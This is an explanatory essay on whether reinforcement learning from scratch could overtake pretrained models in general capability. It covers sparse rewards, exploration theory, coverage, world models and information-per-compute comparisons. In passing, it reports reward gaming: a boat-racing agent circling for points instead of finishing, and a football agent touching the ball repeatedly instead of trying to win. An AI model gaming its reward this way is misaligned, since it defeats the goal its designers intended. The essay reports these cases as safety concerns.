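# Could reinforcement learning from scratch overtake pretrained models in general capability?

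## The two ways of training and what "overtake" would mean

Reinforcement learning (RL) and pretraining are the two main ways of training a general AI system. In RL, an agent tries things out and changes its behaviour to get more of a numerical reward. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a large stored dataset, usually text and pictures that people made. The most capable systems of 2026 are pretrained first and then trained with RL. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the many techniques of modern AI as mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from the simple process of training a predictor on a very large corpus. Most of these systems' knowledge comes from pretraining, according to Transformer's news article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

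Some researchers would rather train an agent from scratch, which means starting from random weights and using no human data or earlier recordings. Nobody knows whether such an agent could become as generally capable as a pretrained model, or how much computation that would take. Researchers measure computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

### Learning from reward

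*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the process as a loop. The environment sends the agent an observation. The agent updates its internal state and applies its policy, the rule that picks an action for each state. The action changes the environment, which sends back a new observation and a reward, and the loop repeats. An episode is the sequence of steps from a starting state to an end state, such as one game of chess. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on.

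Murphy's smallest example is a vertical corridor of five cells in which the agent can move up or down. The episode ends when the agent enters the top or bottom cell, and entering the bottom cell gives the only reward, which is 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, moving down is worth 1 from the lowest of the three middle cells, 0.9 from the one above it and 0.81 from the one above that.

An agent that starts from scratch knows none of these numbers. A standard method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of what action a is worth in state s, and after every step corrects it:

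Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the state the agent lands in, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and η sets the size of the correction. Suppose every estimate starts at zero and η is 0.5. Until the agent first reaches the bottom cell, every correction is also zero, so it learns nothing. The first success raises only the estimate for moving down from the lowest middle cell, to 0.5. The next time the agent moves down from the cell above, the estimate for that move rises to 0.225. The effect of the reward spreads back up the corridor one cell at a time.

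An agent that moves at random from the topmost middle cell reaches the reward in one episode out of four. If the corridor had 99 middle cells, it would reach the reward in only one episode out of a hundred. This is the problem with sparse rewards, which come rarely, often only when a whole task succeeds. The agent has to explore, which means choosing actions to find out what they lead to. The crudest way to explore is to take a random action some fixed fraction of the time.

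Designers have two common remedies. One is to add a shaped reward for partial progress, but this can backfire. In Murphy's example, a football agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. A known fix is to give each state a potential Φ and add a reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′, so that the agent cannot gain by going back and forth. The other remedy is an intrinsic reward, which the agent gives itself, such as a bonus for trying an action it has seldom tried in that state.

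### Learning by prediction

During pretraining, a language model reads a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss, without using an environment.

Suppose "the cat sat on the" appears four times in a toy corpus, three times before "mat" and once before "sofa". A model that gives each word a probability of one half has an average loss of 0.69. A model that gives "mat" three quarters and "sofa" one quarter has a loss of 0.56, the lowest possible. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) states the general result that a model able to represent any function of its input minimizes its loss by reproducing the frequencies in the training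 data. In a real corpus, most long passages occur only once, so to predict unseen text a model has to learn patterns that carry over, such as those in grammar, arithmetic and human behavior.

The model gets a useful correction from every token in the corpus, whereas the corridor agent could wander for hours without one. People have also done the exploring already. A textbook proof is the result of a successful search, and the model can learn from it without going through the failed attempts that came before. But the corpus gives the model no feedback on what would happen if it tried something itself. The model is trained to predict what somebody wrote, which may not be what works.

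### Four routes

Developers can combine reward and prediction in several ways.

| Route | What the system learns from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| RL from scratch, no world model | Reward alone | DQN, DeepMind's Atari player of 2013 |
| RL from scratch with a learned world model | Reward, plus prediction of its own experience | Dreamer |
| Pretraining followed by RL | Human data, then reward | OpenAI's o1 |
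| Pretraining alone | Human data | GPT-3 |

DQN uses the update rule from the corridor example, but with a neural network instead of a table of numbers. It learns how good each action is without building a separate model of how the game works, so researchers call methods like it model-free.

Dreamer adds a world model, which is a learned predictor of what happens next, including what follows from an action. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a probability distribution over the next state, observation and reward, given the current state and action. In the corridor, the model would hold facts such as "down from the second cell leads to the third". Once the agent has learned those facts and found the reward once, it can run thousands of imagined episodes and spread the value to every cell without taking another real step. Dreamer learns its behaviour this way, inside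 a compressed version of the world built from its own play. MuZero, a DeepMind system, plans with a learned model that predicts only what the planning needs, and it reached superhuman play without access to the rules.

An agent like Dreamer still counts as starting from scratch, because the question rules out pretrained models but not prediction. The distinction depends on where the data come from. Dreamer learns to predict the results of its own actions, while a language model learns to predict text that other people wrote. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern RL and a leading advocate of learning from experience, calls for world models and planning in the abstract of his 2025 talk *The Oak Architecture*. He presents a design for an RL agent that has a model and keeps learning in all its parts. Critics and supporters alike sometimes speak as if "pure RL" meant learning everything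 from the reward alone.

Some cases are hard to classify. Google DeepMind's Genie and Meta's V-JEPA 2 are world models too, but they are pretrained at large scale, so an agent that starts from one does not start from scratch. AlphaZero learned board games by self-play (playing against copies of itself), without using human games, but its programmers gave it the exact rules to search with.

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) formalizes pretraining followed by RL. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the simplest of its three algorithms, the Self-Taught Reasoner, the pretrained model writes answers to a set of problems, the trainers discard the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest with the ordinary next-token loss. Then the cycle repeats. The method only works if the model already gets some answers right, because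 otherwise there is nothing to train on. A model that solves a problem one time in a hundred will produce about ten right answers in a thousand attempts. Coverage is how much probability a starting model already gives to good answers or actions, and pretraining is the usual way to get it.

A base model such as GPT-3, which is pretrained without any RL, continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or write more questions, since either can follow a question in a document.

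### How the field got here

For most of the 2010s, RL drew the most attention. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, picks out 2013, when a simple neural network learned Atari games from the pixels on the screen, and March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol by four games to one, about ten years before experts had thought it possible. (AlphaGo began by studying human games, but its successors learned without them.) Attention then shifted to language models. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build GPT-3 and ChatGPT. RL was still used as a finishing step, in which people rewarded the answers they liked. Its role grew from 2024, starting with o1, as developers put pretrained models into practice environments full of coding and mathematics tasks, where a program checks each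 answer and gives the reward. This RL post-training accounts for much of the recent progress in reasoning and computer use. In 2026 investors also began to back the older approach again, with $1.1 billion for David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, describes the company as committed to reaching superintelligence through RL. Sutton co-founded Oak Lab the same year, and BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that it wants to develop intelligence from experience instead of large datasets.

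Which route wins matters to safety researchers. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind research scientist who now heads Convergent Research, argues in Transformer that models trained on a huge sample of human writing acquire roughly human values, close enough that developers can adjust them towards honesty and helpfulness. An agent trained only on reward has no such starting point. In OpenAI's early days, its researchers saw RL agents in a boat-racing game drive in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. *Foom & Doom 2* similarly argues that a pretrained model produces an output because people would produce it in similar circumstances, while a brain-like RL agent produces it as part of a plan shaped by past rewards. Both arguments become somewhat weaker as developers add more RL after pretraining.

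### Efficient with what?

Sample efficiency is how little interaction with the environment an agent needs to reach a given skill, and compute efficiency is how little computation it needs. Improving one often worsens the other. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that methods which first estimate a model of the environment can often reach the best possible sample efficiency, but use more memory and computation to do so. The imagined episodes in the corridor show why, since they save real steps but each one uses FLOP. This tradeoff is good for a robot that breaks when it falls, but may be poor in a simulator that plays a million games overnight. An agent that learns a game in two hours of play may therefore still have used a lot of computation.

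Driving is a popular example of poor sample efficiency. The Transformer article reports that its writer needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence in Florida, while Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on the road and billions more in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's road total is more than 100,000 times as large. The comparison is a bit unfair to Waymo's system, because the total counts every mile its cars have driven rather than the minimum the system needed to learn, and a teenager starts lessons with years of practice at seeing and moving. The comparison also doesn't measure FLOP.

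(The language-model literature sometimes uses "sample efficiency" for something else again, the chance that a model's first answer is a useful one. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data* uses it so. Here it always means interaction with an environment.)

### Three readings of "overtake"

In the weakest sense, "overtake" means that RL from scratch does better at some tasks. This has already happened in chess, where AlphaZero beat Stockfish, the engine that grandmasters train against, without seeing any example games. But skill at one task can be very narrow, and what AlphaZero learned about chess does not help it predict how proteins fold. The learning method does carry over to other tasks, as AlphaZero's supporters point out, but each new task requires a new training run.

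A more demanding reading of "overtake" compares compute. Let C_scratch(k) and C_pre(k) be the FLOP that each route needs to reach skill level k, with pretraining included in C_pre(k). RL from scratch overtakes at k if C_scratch(k) is smaller, which can be true at some levels and not at others. Pretraining might need far less compute up to the level of a competent human and then flatten out as good human examples run short, in which case the two curves would cross somewhere above that level. Much of the enthusiasm for learning without human data rests on the hope that this will happen. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund that invested in Ineffable, describes the company's aim as systems that learn beyond the limits of human-generated data.

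In the strongest sense, "overtake" would mean that one agent trained from scratch does better than pretrained models across most of what people want done. Existing measures of general capability favor pretrained models. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into one scale, on which the leading score rose from 150.00 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 158.55 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. All the record-holders over those months were pretrained language models. Most of the underlying tests use written questions, so an agent that had never encountered a human language could not take them, however capable it was in its own environment. It would first have to learn English from reward and experience, and the FLOP used for that would count toward its training total.

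Training efficiency and generality are separate measures. An agent might reach champion strength at Go with less computation than any pretrained model and never do anything else. Another might become generally capable but need a thousand times as much computation as pretraining, in which case nobody would have a reason to build it unless pretrained models had stopped improving.

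## Theory: how hard it is to find a rare reward

An agent in a short corridor can find the reward by chance, so theorists study rare rewards with a harder environment called the combination lock. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) works through the classical version, in which the agent moves along a chain of states. At each state, the right action leads to the next state and a wrong one ends the episode. The only reward is at the end of the chain, so the agent has to get every step right.

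Suppose the lock has 20 steps and four actions per step. An agent that acts at random opens it about once in 4²⁰ (1.1 trillion) episodes. A simulator running a million episodes a second would take about 13 days to open it once. Each extra step multiplies the wait by four, so a thousand times as much computing power would only allow for five more steps in the same time.

If the agent can recognise the states it has reached and return to them by repeating its actions, it can solve the lock one state at a time. At the first state, it tries actions until one doesn't end the episode. It remembers that action and starts on the second state. The lock has 20 × 4 = 80 combinations of state and action, so the agent needs at most 80 tries. It gets no reward until the last try, and makes progress only because it notices when it has reached a new state.

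A prior also helps. If the agent starts out giving the right action a probability of 0.7 at each of 20 steps, it succeeds about once in 1,250 episodes (0.7²⁰). A pretrained model starts in roughly this position on a task that resembles its training data.

| How the agent explores | Episodes for 20 steps | Episodes for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.1 trillion | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |
| With a prior of 0.7 on each right action | 1,250 | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
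| With a prior of 0.97 on each right action | 2 | 21 |
| By recognising states and returning to them | at most 80 | at most 400 |

The prior slows the exponential growth but doesn't remove it. A prior of 0.7 helps a lot on the short lock but is useless on the long one, where the agent needs something closer to 0.97. Recognising states makes the growth linear and requires no human data.

Theorists call this second approach strategic exploration. A common version is optimism, in which the agent treats any action it hasn't tried enough as if it led to the best possible outcome, and so tries it. According to *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023), the optimistic algorithm R-MAX needs at most S·A·T steps in environments without randomness, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the length of an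 episode. For the lock, that is 20 × 4 × 20 = 1,600 steps, or 80 full episodes.

They also prove a much more pessimistic result. For any RL algorithm and any values of A and T, there is a deterministic environment in which the algorithm needs about T·Aᵀ/2 steps to have an even chance of finding the best policy. The two results are compatible because S is small for the lock but can be enormous in other environments.

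### When there are too many states to list

In the lock, every wrong action leads to the same dead end. Suppose instead that every sequence of actions leads to a different state, as in a branching tree, and only one final state carries a reward. Recognising old states no longer helps, because the agent has to visit the final states one by one until it finds the reward.

A bound on learning time that is polynomial in the number of states helps little when the states are texts or images, because there are so many of them. Every token added to a text produces a new string, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens. A robot's camera hardly ever records exactly the same frame twice, so an agent that counted exact frames would find almost every frame new.

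A neural network turns images into features and generalises from one image to another, rather than treating each as a separate state. However, *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves that in the worst case, good features aren't enough to make learning sample-efficient.

Their hard example is a binary tree with H levels, in which one of the 2^(H−1) final states has a reward of 1 and the others have 0. They give each state a list of d numbers as its features, chosen so that the lists for different states are nearly at right angles to each other. A simple linear rule can then predict the value of every state with only a small error δ. The rule compares a state's features with those of the one state on its level that leads to the reward. But the agent doesn't know which state that is, and the features contain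 no hint. To find a policy that gets at least half the achievable reward, with 90% reliability, it needs on the order of

min{S, 2ᴴ, exp(dδ²/16)}

episodes, provided δ is at least of order √(H/d). With 20 levels the tree has 524,288 final states. Knowing the complete map of the tree wouldn't help, since the bound holds even when only the location of the reward is missing. A second theorem covers features from which a linear rule gives the best action exactly, with a clear margin, and the cost is still exponential.

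An agent that can watch an expert avoids this search. Du and colleagues note that simple imitation needs only a polynomial number of examples when the expert's policy is linear in the features. In the tree, a single demonstration shows the agent the whole path. This is probably the clearest theoretical argument for human data, because the demonstration replaces a search that good features can't shorten.

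Du and colleagues argue that their example isn't unusual, because almost any choice of features makes the tree hard. But that argument applies only to the features, and the reward is still very unusual. Few real tasks put success in one place out of half a million and give the agent no sign anywhere else that it is getting closer. This limits how much the example should worry someone who wants to train from scratch.

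An easier case is one in which many observations come from few underlying states, as when a thousand photographs all show a closed door. Theorists call such an environment a block MDP (a Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard mathematical model of an RL environment). *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tests HOMER, an exploration algorithm, on a "diabolical" combination lock of this type. The agent sees only noisy vectors, misleading rewards draw it away from the right path, and random play finds the best reward with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

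In a block MDP, the number of episodes an agent needs grows with the number of hidden states and with the logarithm of the number of candidate ways to decode the images, but doesn't depend on how many different images the agent might see. However, *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) proves that in some block MDPs, exploring takes more computation than learning to predict from labelled examples of the same observations. The proof relies on a variant of a standard assumption in cryptography, that it is hard to recover a hidden pattern of bits from very noisy data.

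The paper's warm-up example shows why RL is harder than supervised learning here. The environment has two hidden states, and each observation gives only weak evidence of which one produced it. A supervised learner gets labeled observations, so it has to detect a signal of small strength δ. The RL agent gets no labels and can only compare two observations from the same episode. Since both are weak evidence, the signal in the comparison has a strength of about δ². If δ is 0.01, the RL agent has to detect a signal of about 0.0001, a hundred times weaker than the supervised learner's.

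This result comes closer than the other bounds to a direct comparison of reward with prediction, and it favours prediction, but it applies to specially built environments. Golowich and colleagues list several cases in which the difficulty disappears and RL reduces to ordinary prediction, such as when actions have no random effects, or when the agent starts with a dataset that covers everything any policy might reach. A large corpus of human behaviour partly resembles such a dataset, but it doesn't come near to covering everything an agent could do.

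### Why random exploration works at all

DQN learned Atari games by pressing buttons at random, which would have been impossible if the worst case were typical. To find out why this worked, Laidlaw and colleagues listed every state, in some cases tens of millions, of 155 deterministic environments from popular benchmarks, including 67 Atari games. This let them calculate exactly how good each action was.

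A surprising shortcut works in about two thirds of the environments. Suppose the agent takes one action and then plays at random to the end. The first action that gives the best average score is also the best one for a perfect player. PPO, a standard deep RL algorithm, found a perfect policy within five million steps in 80 of the 104 environments with this property, but in only 15 of the 51 without it.

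The combination lock has this property too. If the agent plays randomly after its first action, the right first action has a tiny chance of leading to the reward, and a wrong one has none. But the agent would need hundreds of billions of random episodes to detect the difference. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define an effective horizon, which combines how many steps the agent has to look ahead with how many random playthroughs it needs to judge each option. The amount of experience needed grows exponentially with the effective horizon instead of the full length of the episode, and in most of their environments the effective horizon is far shorter. It also predicts when a shaped reward or a pretrained starting policy will help. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the explanation to environments with randomness.

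So the exponential bounds are a poor guide to the typical benchmark, but results on these benchmarks may not carry over to many other tasks. Laidlaw and colleagues limited episodes to between 10 and 200 steps, partly to keep the number of states manageable. People also designed most of these games to be fun, so a beginner usually scores something in the first minute, which isn't true of a task such as proving a hard theorem.

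### Coverage: what a starting model contributes

The 0.7 prior on the lock is an example of coverage. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, work out what coverage does for an RL algorithm and what it doesn't do. They consider a model that receives a prompt x and produces an answer y. Write π_ref(y|x) for the probability that the starting model gives that answer, and π*(y|x) for the probability under the best policy. "Best" here means the highest reward after a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the two:

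C_cov = max π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

The coefficient is roughly the number of answers you have to sample from the starting model to get a very good one. If the best policy always opens the 20-step lock, the coefficient is about 1,250 for the agent with the 0.7 prior and 1.1 trillion for the random agent.

The theorem depends on two main assumptions. One is that policies have a linear softmax form, which means that training can only reweight the starting model:

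π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(⟨θ, φ(x,y)⟩ / β)

Here φ(x,y) is a list of d features of the answer, and θ is the list of weights that the algorithm learns. Learning only θ is similar to freezing a pretrained network and training only its last layer. The other assumption is that the algorithm can get answers only through a sampling oracle. It can sample an answer from the model, using the original weights or new ones, but it can't look up the best answer directly, and it gets an answer's features only when that answer is sampled.

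Foster and colleagues then count two costs. T_data is the number of answers for which the algorithm asks to see the reward, and T_comp is the number it generates. They prove that, with rewards scaled to a maximum of 1, an algorithm must either ask for the rewards of at least an eighth of all possible answers or have

T_comp ≥ c · min{C_cov, e^(1/(2β)), e^(β²d/2)}

for some constant c. The middle term reflects the penalty, which limits how far the best policy can move from the starting model. The last term is the cost of guessing the weights blindly.

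In the proof, one excellent answer has a very low probability under the starting model. The algorithm can sample from the starting model until the answer appears, which takes about C_cov draws. It can also change the weights and sample from the new model, but this works only if the new weights point almost exactly in the right direction. When there are many features, a blind guess at the weights almost never does.

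The number of rewards doesn't have to grow in the same way. Differences in reward depend only on d weights, so a modest number of well-chosen answers is enough to determine the weights. Foster and colleagues cite an earlier algorithm, XPO, that needs only about d²/ε² rewards to get within ε of the best policy, however bad the coverage. But an algorithm still has to find those well-chosen answers among all the possible ones. With unlimited computing power, it could examine every answer without using any rewards. A realistic algorithm has to generate the answers, so the search still takes computation even when it doesn't take many rewards.

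The paper also presents SpannerSampling, an algorithm that comes close to the limit. It generates many pairs of answers from the starting model but collects rewards only when the two answers in a pair differ in a new way. The number of rewards stays polynomial, while the number of generated answers grows in proportion to C_cov.

This looks very bad for an agent that starts from random weights, since its coverage of any long answer is close to that of random typing. But the theorem assumes fixed features, whereas an agent trained from scratch learns its features, and it applies only to one hard task attempted from one starting point. It also doesn't require coverage to come from human data, so an agent could in principle build up coverage of a hard task by first learning easier ones. Later sections discuss how much coverage language models needed in experiments.

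Good coverage at the start isn't always enough either. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies REINFORCE, the simple algorithm behind most RL post-training. It constructs a problem in which the starting model finds the best answer at least about once in six tries, but training then pushes the probability of that answer down to almost nothing, even as the average reward rises. REINFORCE can recover, but only after exponentially many steps. A penalty for straying from the starting model doesn't prevent this, but in the class of models the paper analyses, regularly updating the penalty's reference point to the latest version of the model does.

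### Must a general agent learn to predict?

Coverage is about finding one reward, but general capability means reaching many different goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals that take many steps must have learned a world model, which is encoded in its behaviour.

The proof extracts the model by giving the agent choices. For example, a door might open on 70% of pushes. An observer gives the agent a goal it can meet either by pressing a red button and then having the door open at most k times in the next 100 pushes, or by pressing a blue button and having it open more than k times. A capable agent presses the button for the likelier outcome, so it presses blue when k is 50 and red when k is 90. The observer tries different values of k, finds that the agent switches at around 70, and concludes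 that the door opens 70% of the time. Repeating this for every state and action recovers the rules of the whole environment from the agent's choices alone.

Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for them. Let n be the largest number of sub-goals in the goals that the agent can handle, and let δ be its failure rate compared with a perfect agent. If the true probability of some transition is P, the error in the extracted estimate is at most

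√( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

For the door, if an agent has a failure rate of 10% on goals of up to 101 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.07. With 10,001 sub-goals, it is at most 0.007. Even with a failure rate of 90% at that length, the error is only about 0.02, so an agent that only occasionally succeeds at very long goals must still encode an accurate model.

Richens and colleagues also show that the result fails for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent can perform perfectly and reveal nothing about the probabilities. The original proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of the environment and never acts randomly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and shows that a smaller set of goals is enough.

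Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. Their theorem shows that a general agent's behaviour must encode a predictive model of its environment, however the agent was trained. It doesn't require the agent to learn that model before RL begins or from data recorded by others, so it isn't an argument for pretraining. An agent like Dreamer can meet the requirement without human data. Even an agent without a separate world model could meet it, if training on enough different goals forced the same information into its policy.

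The theorem does count against a very strict version of RL from scratch, in which the agent learns a general skill from reward without learning how the world works. It also gives a reason to train the agent explicitly on prediction, since the agent has to learn how the world works anyway and every step of experience contains some of that information, even when there is no reward. In the combination lock, an agent can learn which actions lead forward long before it finds the reward.

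But a world model doesn't by itself make rare rewards easy to find. In Du and colleagues' tree, the agent may know every branch and still have to search half a million final states for the reward. The theorem also doesn't establish what resources it takes to acquire the model, and pretraining could still be the most efficient way to do it.

### Ways around the worst case

Resets let an agent start again from a state it has already reached. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) describes a problem where an agent that always starts at the beginning needs exponentially many samples, but a polynomial number is enough if it can jump to any state. The agent has exponentially many actions to choose from, and each attempt to move on ends the episode at least half the time, so without jumps it reaches the twentieth step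 less than once in 500,000 episodes. The problem is this hard even though a linear rule gives the exact value of every action and the best action is clearly better than the rest.

Simulators usually allow resets, which Go-Explore, discussed later, uses in Atari games. A language model can also continue from any half-finished text. Foster and colleagues show that, with such resets and a further assumption about the best policy, the work required depends on coverage of each token instead of the whole answer. For the lock with the 0.7 prior, the relevant ratio falls from 1,250 to 1/0.7, or about 1.4. A robot that has dropped a glass, or a company that has launched a bad product, can't return to an earlier state.

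Shaped rewards can have a similar effect. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) compares a reward for the final answer with a process reward, which checks after every token whether the answer is still correct. With N tokens and k choices for each, the number of reward checks in the worst case grows with kᴺ for the final reward and only with N·k for the process reward. For a lock with 20 steps and four actions, that is about 1.1 trillion checks versus 80. The proof uses a simplified linear model, but the reason is general, since a process reward lets the agent fix one step before it has to guess the next. But somebody has to supply the checker. A programmer who can tell whether each step is right often knows the solution already, in which case human knowledge enters through the reward instead of the data.

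A curriculum, a series of increasingly difficult tasks, avoids the need to judge each step. Suppose a trainer first places the agent one step from the end of the lock. Random play succeeds about once in four episodes, so the agent soon learns the last action. The trainer then moves the start back one step, and the agent again has only one new action to find. Twenty stages of about four episodes each take about 80 episodes in total. In terms of coverage, each stage gives the agent a good starting policy for the next. But the series can't have large gaps, and someone has to know which tasks lie between a beginner's and an expert's.

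In self-play, an agent plays against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. Even two Go players who move at random produce a winner, and two copies of the same agent each win about half their games however strong they become. The reward is therefore never rare, even though a beginner would almost never beat a champion. This works well when the designers want an agent that is good at beating its opponent. It doesn't solve the problem for a task like curing a disease, where competing agents would still get no reward until one of them found a drug that works.

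## How much a model learns per unit of compute from reward and from prediction

Self-play keeps an agent winning about half its games, which is the best case for learning from a win-or-lose reward. Even then, the result of a whole game provides only one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Training uses compute on every token a model reads or writes, so researchers can compare how many bits reward and prediction provide per FLOP.

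Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, makes this comparison in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. GPT-4 chooses among about 100,000 tokens, and it takes about 16 bits to specify one of them. That is the most a completely ignorant model can learn from seeing the next token. A model that knows how common each token is has about 11 bits left to learn. One that also makes good use of the preceding text has about 3, and Ord takes this as the figure for most of pretraining. As a check, Ord divides the capacity of GPT-4's weights, about 3 × 10¹³ bits, by its roughly 10¹³ training tokens and again gets 3. (This is a loose check, because it counts what the weights could hold rather than what they learned.)

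In RL on reasoning problems, the model writes out long reasoning and a program marks only the final answer. The first version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens for each problem from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. A right-or-wrong mark gives at most one bit of information, so the model learns at most about 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that a model writes a million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour or two, which lowers the limit to a millionth of a bit per token.

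If prediction provides 3 bits per token, reward provides 30,000 times less information than prediction for a 10,000-token answer and 3 million times less for a million-token answer. Ord's headline range is a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000, and the low end corresponds to answers of about 300 tokens. Partial credit narrows the gap only modestly, since a mark on a 16-point scale carries up to four bits, which cuts the factor of 30,000 to 7,500.

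As Ord points out, all of these figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less from either kind of training. They also don't account for hardware efficiency. Generating text uses hardware less efficiently than reading it, so RL looks somewhat worse when compute is measured in GPU-hours rather than FLOP.

### Why an untrained model learns least

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) credits the usual calculation to Ord and to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel's version splits it into two terms:

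bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

Long answers reduce the first term. The second depends on the pass rate p, the probability that the model gets the answer right:

bits per sample = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a pass rate of 50%, each pass-or-fail mark gives the model 1 bit of information. At 0.1%, a mark gives about 0.011 bits on average. A success gives about ten bits but happens only once in a thousand attempts, so successes contribute 0.0100 bits to that average. Failures are so predictable that the model learns almost nothing from them, and they contribute only 0.0014 bits.

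The table compares how much a model learns from a grade on its answer with how much it learns from being shown the right answer. It assumes the answer is a single token and that the model gives every option the same probability.

| Number of options | Bits from a right-or-wrong mark | Bits from seeing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 0.00018 | 16.6 |

The last row describes an untrained language model giving one-token answers. It learns about 90,000 times as much from seeing the next token as from being told whether its guess was right, and it would need about 300,000 guesses for a 95% chance of being right at least once. When answers are 10,000 tokens long and 0.1% of them pass, the effects of length and pass rate multiply. If prediction gives 3 bits per token, as Ord assumes, that is about 2.6 million times as many as reward gives.

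This is the coverage problem from the previous section, measured per unit of compute. Pretraining raises the pass rate, so the model learns more from each later FLOP of RL. A curriculum can do the same by keeping the tasks at the right difficulty, but it can't change the length of the answers.

Search can supply more information than the final result alone. AlphaZero's network learns to predict who wins and to match the move preferences that its search produces at every turn. In Hex, where players try to connect two sides of a board, a 9 × 9 board has 81 cells, so naming the best first move takes up to 6.3 bits. Later moves have fewer free cells to choose from, but a game that fills the board can supply up to about 400 bits, instead of the one bit from the result. The search takes compute, perhaps 64 steps for each move, but the agent needs it to choose moves anyway. So Ord's factor applies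 to RL that learns only from the final result, not to every method that starts from scratch.

### Some bits matter more than others

Suppose a model reads a 10,000-token solution to a geometry problem. By Ord's count, predicting the text supplies about 30,000 bits, most of them about wording and layout. A reward for a correct solution supplies only one bit, but that bit is about correctness, which is what the trainers care about. If only one of the 30,000 bits from prediction helped the model solve geometry problems, reward and prediction would be equally efficient for that purpose.

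*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* uses this argument to explain two results that should be reversed if only the number of bits mattered. Ten steps of RL often clearly improve a pretrained model, while ten steps of pretraining achieve practically nothing. RL also does better than repeatedly training a model to predict its own successful answers, even though that training gives a correction at every token. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) similarly argues that reward supplies few useful bits but separates them cleanly from noise, whereas a model that learns by prediction has to absorb many irrelevant bits.

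Ord accepts that some bits of information are worth more than others, and that the exact wording of a hastily written internet comment is worth almost nothing. Ord guesses that the shortage of information in RL limits how many things a model learns, but not how well it learns them. RL can make a model extremely good at the tasks it practises, while pretraining teaches it about Ming dynasty politics and thousands of other subjects that nobody had in mind. DeepMind hoped its Atari agent would use what it learned in one game to play others, but training on one game usually made it worse at learning the next.

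Reward provides few bits per unit of compute, which puts a general agent trained from scratch at a disadvantage. Those bits can be enough when a pretrained model needs only a small change to its behaviour, but an untrained agent also has to learn what pretraining would have taught it. *How Can LLM RL Work* similarly argues that RL succeeds on tasks that are relatively few bits away from what the model can already do, and that learning a language from nothing isn't one of them.

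### Does RL also improve more slowly?

A second essay, Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, examines how much performance improves as developers add compute. It compares RL training with inference, the computation a finished model uses to answer a question. A model can use more inference by writing a longer chain of reasoning.

The main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1. A hundred times more inference raised o1's score on AIME from about 20% to 80%. A hundred times more RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase was therefore worth about 30 percentage points for inference and 16.5 for RL. Ord rounds this to a ratio of two to one, so the climb from 20% to 80% takes twice as many tenfold increases with RL, or 10,000 times as much compute. (Without the rounding it would be about 4,300 times.)

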